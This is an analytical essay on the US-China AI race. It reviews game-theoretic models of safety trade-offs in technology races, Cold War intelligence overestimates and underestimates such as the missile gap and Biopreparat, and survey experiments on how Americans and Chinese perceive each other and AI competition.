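Governments in an AI race also decide how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

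They also gave the teams a level of "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities fall between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% |
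| Both teams' | 42% | 23% |

Overestimating a rival's hostility would act much like raising enmity, which measures how badly each side expects to fare if the other wins. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the risk. Two governments that each overestimate the harm the other would do after winning will take fewer precautions, even if they agree exactly on who is ahead.

Less intuitively, information about capability can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has an even chance of being ahead, and at these settings it gains too little by cutting corners to make it worthwhile. When both capabilities are known, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a team that is ahead by 0.8 will choose a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.4, it will choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises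 from 20% to 60%. Both an overestimate of a rival's capability and an accurate report that the race is close are therefore dangerous.

More information can make a race more dangerous, but teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues made the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

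Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race in which luck helps determine the winner. They find that information about both sides' capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, whereas rivals that learn they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger only if the race is highly "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Otherwise, the race is safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

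The value of an accurate estimate of Chinese AI therefore depends on how much a lead of a few months would matter. If it would matter little, publishing an estimate that shows a narrow gap should do no great harm and might prevent wild guesses. The same estimate could push both sides into taking more risks if a short lead would decide the rivalry.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results about fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been reason enough to hurry. The case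 is better evidence for the effect of overestimating a rival's capability. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner uses the technology, so only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let both states affect the risk, each took fewer precautions because it received less of the benefit from its own care. This more worrying version resembles AI more closely, since the country in second place will still be running powerful systems.

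Some states keep racing even when they are far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a state that is behind will wait to use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that it is not very capable or that the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper's model also implies that a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. American officials who want a large lead for safety's sake would therefore need to know both how large the lead is and how much Beijing fears an American victory.

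### The case for mutual restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the argument, made by Aschenbrenner among others, that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. They grant its assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that racing is disastrous if these assumptions are true.

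A nuclear-armed rival that expected an AI project to take away its deterrent would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Even without an attack, an AI able to overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower the country that made it. Such an AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy.

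Katzke and Futerman concede that a rival might not attack if it thought it could still win the race. If China was losing but overestimated its own AI, the mistake might therefore keep it from attacking, and correcting the mistake could be dangerous.

From these dangers they conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. Their payoff table appears to have two entries reversed. In the printed version, a state would do better to restrain even if its rival raced, which contradicts their text. With those entries swapped, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. The trust threshold is then only 1/9, so a government would need to believe there was about an 11% chance that its rival would restrain. A treaty could therefore work with very imperfect inspections.

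This low figure depends on the mild penalty for restraining alone. Katzke and Futerman say that the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with mutual racing, which is correct if the other payoffs stay the same. But their assumptions imply that a state without superintelligence would be at the mercy of a state that had it, which they describe as a worst case. If restraining alone is worth −100, the threshold rises to about 93%. They could reply that mutual racing would be nearly as bad, and if it is worth −90, the threshold falls to about 56%. Their case is strong if mutual racing is almost as dangerous as losing, but much weaker if it is only somewhat dangerous.

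Another of their examples shows how overestimating China's capability could tip the decision. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If the true chance of China succeeding were 5%, the same government ought to hold back.

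Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. This is plausible, though they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to find. They also expect it to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which is doubtful because companies develop their most capable models as commercial products.

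### The payoffs nobody knows

The payoffs in all of these models are assumptions, so the models can't show how bad it would really be to come second in AI, how much the winner would gain, or how dangerous the race itself is.

How much a country loses by coming second depends largely on whether AI produces a sudden military leap or spreads gradually through the economy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that if advanced AI spread gradually, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up militarily. A country that held back alone would then lose some ground but could recover it, so the trust threshold would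 be fairly low.

They also take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, noting that experts are divided. That probability affects the value of racing, whether one side races or both do. If it is high, even a government bent on dominance has reason to prefer restraint. If it is very low, racing alone may be worth more than mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

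The gain from winning depends on what a government wants, so evidence about Chinese aims bears on the payoffs as well as on p. The two countries' payoffs may also differ. Suppose racing alone is worth 3 to the United States but 5 to China. China will race whatever it expects the Americans to do, and an American government that thinks Chinese restraint very unlikely is right to race as well. If racing alone is worth only 3 to China too, and China trusts the Americans enough to restrain itself, the same American belief is wrong and keeps both countries from the outcome they like best.

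## The bomber gap, the missile gap and the opposite errors

The Cold War offers real examples of the kind of mistaken beliefs that these models assume. The United States has declassified many of its old estimates of Soviet forces, so researchers can compare them with later counts of those forces. Twice in the 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead when it was not. In later decades they also made the opposite mistake.

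### The bomber gap

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, foreign observers counted 28 new Soviet long-range bombers, which NATO called Bisons. According to the usual account, the Soviet air force had fewer than 28 and flew some of them past twice. American analysts estimated how many heavy bombers Soviet factories could build, partly from American production experience, and forecast several hundred by about 1960. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers of its own, gave the highest figures. After Senate hearings in 1956, Congress voted the Air Force more money than President Eisenhower had requested.

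The correction began that July, when the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, made its first flights over the Soviet Union. It photographed nine bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons. The Soviet force never came near the forecasts, and in 1972 it had only about 195 heavy bombers, including tankers. Moscow had put its main effort into missiles instead. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, describe how fear of Soviet missiles replaced fear of Soviet bombers just as the evidence was disproving the bomber gap.

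### How factories became forecasts

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour, and nobody could shoot it down. In March 1957, *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57*, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, judged that the Soviet Union had enough industry to mass-produce the missiles it was developing. It expected a shortage of electronic equipment to hold back output until about 1958.

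That August, the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik shocked the American public, but officials had known that a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of the year, as Ryan and Keeley recount in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. In a special estimate that December, US intelligence judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and suggested that it might be a crash programme.

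Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret CIA history that the agency released in 2011, gives the most detailed account of what followed. American analysts could track Soviet test flights, but they could not find any operational launch sites. A panel of outside experts and military officers had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August the Soviets had run only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but still thought that up to 400 or 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962.

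The next major estimate, which the agencies approved in February 1960, was the first to focus on missiles on launchers. Its low forecast was based on the output of one factory and its high forecast on the output of two. The estimate therefore used Soviet production capacity to predict how many missiles Soviet leaders would order. In fact, they had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and to wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts, who did not know about this decision, saw the SS-6 tests continuing and inferred, not unreasonably, that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely.

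The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June accepted mass production as fact.

The table compares successive forecasts with the number of launchers that later analysis found. Most of the figures come from Parkinson and Potter's history.

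| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Air Force forecast for mid-1961 | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

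The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. The forecast for mid-1963 was only four or five times too high, because by then the Soviets were deploying missiles in numbers.

### How the agencies disagreed

The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, a quarter of the Air Force's figure, and by June 1961 they had lowered this to "a few", which was right. Their accuracy is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems because, as Bird and Bird point out, the services expected these forecasts to affect their share of the defence budget. Forecasting a large Soviet missile force strengthened the Air Force's case for more money, while forecasting a small one helped the Army and Navy, which were competing with it. Bird and Bird also find that little evidence supported any of the service forecasts,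 including the low ones.

Politicians made the estimates harder to correct. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. The new method was better, but Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why it had changed, and his committees questioned the CIA director, Allen Dulles, for an afternoon.

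Dulles then ordered a review of every suspected launch site. Of about 95 sites, the reviewers could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. They classed four more as possible. Roland Inlow, the CIA analyst in charge of studying missile production, calculated that building a force of the size forecast would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and he doubted that so many could escape notice. The Air Force concluded from the same lack of sightings that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Neither side could prove its case while most of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed.

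U-2 flights might have settled the question earlier, but Eisenhower had halted them for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to two of the suspected sites, and the flights ended. In August the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for Britain and the United States, reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. Even then the CIA thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, though it conceded that a strict reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50.

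By September, the satellites had covered more than half of the territory where launch sites were most likely. The agencies then cut their estimate to 10–25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", one of its four reasons. This argument was circular, because fear of Soviet aggression rested partly on those same missiles, and Kaufmann treats this kind of circularity as a sign of threat inflation.

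The September estimate still showed a real Soviet threat to Europe. New evidence supported the earlier figure for medium-range missiles. The Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within range of European NATO targets, so West German officials had good reason to fear Soviet missiles in 1961.

### Why the United States kept building

After 1957 the United States started or sped up about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union, according to Bird and Bird. It deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

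The September 1961 estimate did not stop this build-up, in part because President Kennedy had already accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes that spring. The estimate also gave him a reason to continue, because it still forecast, correctly, that Soviet leaders would want several hundred launchers. A later estimate, which the State Department has published, put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

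Domestic bargaining mattered too. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball traces the final number of Minuteman missiles largely to a compromise between Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, and an Air Force that wanted many more. McNamara gave uncertainty about Soviet plans as the main reason. In a 1967 speech, he said the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known in 1961 what the Soviets were planning, but he defended the decision based on the information he had then.

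The American missile build-up of the 1960s may have helped produce the threat that Americans had feared. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers, far more than the United States. A spiral theorist would see these as a response to the American build-up. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they might have sought parity whatever Washington did.

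### Mistaken sprints

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, call the missile gap a "mistaken sprint", meaning a rush to build a weapon because of a false belief that a rival is ahead or close behind. Their other main example is the American rush to build an atomic bomb for fear of a German one. The German leadership decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942, after its advisers said a bomb would take three or four years. The American project cost 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944. Soviet spies also stole secrets from it, which let the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

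Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb, given how little anyone knew about the German programme in 1942. Their fear of a German bomb was mistaken but not unreasonable. It is harder to explain why the work continued. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project for that reason, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan was still going on, and the bomb was nearly finished. As with the American missiles in 1961, the project had acquired other purposes by the time the original fear proved false.

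Their account of the missile gap needs some correction. They quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, as saying that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs". The estimate gave 10 to 25, and the figure of four comes from later analysis. They also argue that the American sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs. The sprint probably increased the number of missiles, but the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in 1957, before the missile gap controversy began.

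### When the estimates were too low

American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet Union before. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953. They tested one in August 1949.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found a longer run of low estimates. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared American secretaries of defense's forecasts of Soviet strategic forces, starting in 1962, with what the Soviets later deployed. Even the high end of the forecasts usually fell short. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that there was no sign that the Soviets were seeking a strategic force as large as the American one. Within about five years, they had more ICBMs than the United States. Analysts may have been overcorrecting for the missile gap, or they may have expected the Soviets to stop at a number that Americans would have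 thought sufficient.

Wohlstetter's finding refutes the claim that American officials always exaggerated. It does not show that their estimates were usually too low, because he started counting just after their largest overestimate. A sample starting in 1955 would have looked much more mixed.

In 1976, partly in response to his criticism, the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts, known as Team B, produce rival estimates from the same secret files the agency's own analysts used. The most controversial of Team B's three panels, led by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims. It accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war.

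Pipes was right that analysts filled gaps in their knowledge with American experience. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from the missile gap years acknowledged "considerable reliance" on analogy with American technology in judging the accuracy of Soviet missiles. But his panel also made errors. Anne Cahn (1993), in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*, noted that the panel expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. A Senate committee later criticised the choice of members, who all came from one side of the debate. Defenders of Team B reply that the Soviet armed forces did plan to fight a nuclear war, but the panel tended to confuse planning for such a war with wanting one or expecting to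 win it.

The clearest underestimate was of Soviet biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them, and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

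This case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because the treaty had no inspections and the forbidden work looked like ordinary medical research. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed the Americans were still making them until he visited their former sites in 1991 and found nothing. The United States was too trusting about Soviet biological weapons during the same period that some Soviet officials were too suspicious of American ones.

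### The Able Archer scare

Soviet leaders also feared an American nuclear attack that nobody in Washington was planning. In 1981 their intelligence services began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs of one. Officers in Western capitals had to report signs such as lights on late in government ministries. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, many officers sent in alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe an attack was coming. Those reports then seemed to confirm the Soviet leaders' fear.

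In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. The Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner two months earlier, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

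Historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. Simon Miles (2020) used Eastern European archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* to argue that Soviet commanders knew it was only an exercise and that the danger of war was small.

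Operation RYaN is better evidence than Able Archer that Soviet leaders overestimated American hostility. They took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously enough to search for signs of one for years, whether or not they panicked that November. President Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn how many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of the United States.

### What carries over to AI

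Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who set up two Pentagon organisations for military AI. In his *Written Testimony* to a Senate forum on AI in December 2023, he warned that exaggerated claims and poor knowledge of other countries' military AI were "fueling a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation" (Shanahan, 2023). He feared that the United States and China would both rush unproven systems into service. The process he described is much like that of the missile gap, though he did not mention it.

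His proposed remedies included regularly updated comparisons of American, Chinese and Russian AI, and talks between defence officials with practical experience of the technology. He also wanted a large increase in military AI funding and wrote that the United States "cannot afford to slow down". A Chinese general could accept all his reasoning and give Beijing the same advice, so better information might not slow the race.

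The most direct parallel is between factories and chips. An analyst who knows how many advanced chips China has can estimate the most its developers could train. Treating that maximum as a forecast would repeat the mistake of 1960, because developers may use their chips for something else, as the Soviets used the SS-6 mainly to launch spacecraft. Boasts are also a problem in both cases. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake AI progress fairly easily and lead its rivals to pursue abilities that nobody has.

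As with hidden launch sites, it is hard to prove that unreleased models don't exist, so people can cite them to support almost any estimate. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the security specialist Carlos Perez accepts that the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

AI has no equivalent of Corona, which gave analysts a count of Soviet missiles that nearly everyone eventually accepted. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that detecting a secret Soviet nuclear test was much easier than recognising when a rival's AI has crossed a critical threshold. Tests of open-weight Chinese models are only a partial substitute, because they show what exists today, whereas the missile gap was mainly a dispute about the future.

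AI capabilities can also change faster than missile forces did. The Soviets needed about two years to build an early ICBM complex, so satellites could find one long before it was ready. A developer can finish training a new model within months, so an accurate assessment may be out of date before officials act on it. False reassurance is therefore more dangerous than it was with missiles, but it is also harder to justify years of spending with one alarming report.

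Hatz describes work by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even very strict secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind. If Ord is right, an American sprint prompted by an overestimate of China could speed up Chinese AI as well, making the original estimate look correct.

### Which cases people remember

Lessons drawn from these episodes are subject to selection bias. People remember overestimates that were followed by expensive build-ups and underestimates that were followed by nasty surprises, but they mostly forget accurate forecasts. Few people have heard that American intelligence agencies counted Soviet medium-range missiles fairly well, or that they expected Sputnik.

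Writers also choose the cases that suit their argument. Belfield and Ruhl, who worry about needless races, discuss two overestimates at length and no underestimates, though they say that not every sprint is a mistake. Someone who wanted to speed up American AI could write an equally persuasive article about the underestimates of the 1949 Soviet atomic test, the Soviet missiles of the late 1960s and Biopreparat.

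A fairer method is to score every forecast in a series, as Wohlstetter tried to do for part of one series. American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were far too high in early 1960, about right in September 1961 and much too low a few years later, although the rival and most of the agencies were the same throughout. That record gives no reason to adjust today's estimates of Chinese AI up or down by a standard amount.

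## Experiments and surveys on how Americans and Chinese see each other

Historians can show that the missile gap was a mistake, but they cannot test whether the United States would have built fewer missiles if senators had been better informed in 1960. Experimenters can test the effect of information on a small scale by randomly dividing volunteers into groups, changing one thing that each group reads, and comparing their answers. If the groups are large and their answers clearly differ, the text is almost certainly the reason.

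### One action, two explanations

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) is the most direct test of spiral thinking in the two countries. In 2016 the researchers ran parallel survey experiments on members of the American and Chinese publics, with one conflict scenario set in the South China Sea and another in Hawaii. According to the summary in *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, Americans and Chinese both thought that their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

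The scenarios were invented, so nobody can check the answers against true motives. But if Americans call an American deployment defensive and Chinese people call the same deployment offensive, at least one public is wrong. The experiment shows that the two publics disagree in the way the spiral model predicts, but not which of them misperceives the other.

Some Chinese respondents may also have thought it wiser to give a stranger a patriotic answer, which would exaggerate the difference between the two countries' average answers. This bias matters less when researchers compare two random groups of Chinese respondents, because both groups should be about equally cautious.

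Abbe describes a study in which Daniel Ames and colleagues (2012) asked US adults about military activity in the South China Sea. Respondents said they wanted both sides to de-escalate, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer that only China escalate. In game theory terms, they saw themselves as players in an assurance game and the Chinese as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Those who felt they had little in common with Chinese people were more likely to see them as competitive and intent on dominance.

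### When seeing the other side's view backfires

Making people think about how threatening their own country looks may not make them less likely to support escalation. Kertzer and his co-authors asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a policy. This increased Americans' support for answering a de-escalatory step with another. But it increased Chinese respondents' support for escalation, because they took the American step as a sign of weakness. Abbe thinks the exercise strengthened their existing tendency to see American actions as tests of resolve rather than offers of trust.

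This makes sense if perspective-taking relies only on what a person already believes. If someone who thinks Washington wants to dominate Asia tries to see a crisis from the American side, they will imagine a government looking for its next chance to gain power.

In one experiment that Abbe reviews, Chinese students were better than American students at taking account of a partner's point of view. The students moved objects around a grid on the instructions of a partner who could not see all of the objects. About 65% of the American students reached for the wrong object or had to ask what their partner meant, compared with a single Chinese student. A later comparison of British and Taiwanese adults found similar biases in both groups, so the Chinese advantage may not be general.

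Competition seems to matter more than nationality. When students in Zhejiang province played a game about sharing money, taking their partner's perspective made them send more under cooperative conditions and less under competitive ones. But in a simulated arms race played by pairs of Canadians, pairs in which both players took the other's perspective reached peaceful outcomes more often, while pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other person's feelings, reached them less often.

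People may also try to see the other side's fears and get them wrong. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested this with 839 Americans and two domestic issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half the participants rated how the issue threatened them on nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Those who also thought the issue was dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who did not were accurate less often than chance, but their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests they were trying. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not make the guesses much more accurate.

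This is a problem for the usual advice to officials. An American who considers the chip controls harmless most needs to understand Chinese alarm about them, but on this evidence is also least likely to guess its causes correctly. Officials would do better to ask Chinese experts what worries them than to imagine it. Abbe recommends a similar approach, "perspective seeking".

In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves (2023) had nearly 5,000 Americans take the view of a Chinese or Indian leader before giving their opinion of international treaties. According to Landau-Wells, the exercise increased cooperation only among people with particular party loyalties.

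### Reassuring facts and feelings of power

Bell and Quek (2025) tested other remedies in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, running parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to calm a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two countries' economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat, and Bell and Quek conclude that the security dilemma is relatively hard to escape, at least between these two countries.

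However, a short questionnaire prompt is a weak treatment. Respondents read that defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, whereas a costly signal, as Glaser and Kydd use the term, is closer to seeing a rival dismantle its missiles. The result is evidence against the hope that better public messaging will ease tensions, but much weaker evidence against inspections or real concessions.

Feeling powerful may also make a country more fearful, though most people would guess the opposite. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2025) reports experiments in China and the United States in which feeling powerful made people perceive more threat. Among Russian elites, those who thought Russia powerful tended to see more danger. In declassified American documents from the Cold War, he found that officials' sense of American power went along with more fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.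 These studies were not about AI, but they suggest that telling Washington it is well ahead might not make it less afraid of Beijing.

### What people read about an AI arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about AI directly. Their survey of 2,000 American adults, which they ran in June 2018 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), included an experiment on the US-China rivalry. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", with both countries spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. One group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

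- an official of the National Security Council said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for AI that serves everyone.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

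On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. The articles from the security official and from Hawking had little effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment, by 27% according to Zhang and Dafoe. Respondents answered on a scale, so this doesn't necessarily mean that 27% fewer people agreed. His article was also the only one after which people clearly preferred cooperation to military investment.

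Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, even though both were about catastrophic war. The messenger may have mattered, or Hawking's appeal to common humanity may have distracted people from the danger. The result could also be partly luck, since only one of the three articles and two statements had an effect.

Zhang and Dafoe's experiment measured what an extra argument adds once people have accepted the idea of an arms race, although people often cite it as a test of arms-race language. Every participant, including the group that saw no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning. A test of the idea itself would need a group that read about American and Chinese AI with no mention of a race. The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used anything like today's AI, and opinions may have been easier to change then.

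### Who Americans think is ahead

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Some 46% called American research above average or the best in the world, and 52% said this of Chinese research, though no respondent compared the two directly. Zhang and Dafoe thought both figures were too low, because the two countries led the world by almost any measure. They also thought the United States was ahead of China, and cited a 2018 study by Jeffrey Ding that put China's AI capability at about half of America's. The public was therefore underestimating China in absolute terms while slightly overrating it relative to the United States.

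By 2026 the belief in a Chinese lead was much clearer. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans were three times as likely to call China more advanced in developing AI as to call the United States more advanced. Seth and Quaggin, in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, put the share naming China at more than a third, which implies that only about one in eight named the United States. Many said they were not sure. Pew surveyed members of a representative panel of US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

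If American developers were still ahead that month, this was a nationwide overestimate of Chinese capability. But "more advanced" is vague, and some people may have been thinking of factory robots or how widely Chinese companies use AI rather than who had the best frontier model.

Americans had meanwhile become a little less hostile to China. In Pew surveys that Abbe cites, the share calling China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. The share viewing China favourably rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, though 71% still had an unfavourable view and 60% called China a competitor. A public can rate a rival's technology above its own while becoming slightly less afraid of the rival. The figures also complicate Abbe's suggestion that Americans may now be as ready to escalate as the Chinese respondents were in 2016. That was plausible in 2024, but only a new experiment could confirm it.

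### What Americans would give up to stay ahead

Polls on whether the United States should lead in AI give different impressions depending on the question. Pew found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the country to be the world leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and its title suggests much broader support. Neither question mentioned any trade-offs of leadership.

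Answers differ when the question states a trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. An earlier poll reported by TIME found that large majorities in both parties were sceptical of racing China without domestic rules.

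These results make it hard to claim that American voters are demanding a race, but they are weaker evidence that voters would accept a deal with Beijing. People may want stricter rules because they worry about job losses or deepfakes, or because they doubt that rules would make the US lose its lead. The questions also don't specify how China would respond. To find out whether Americans see an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, pollsters would have to ask twice, once supposing that China also slows down and once supposing that it doesn't.

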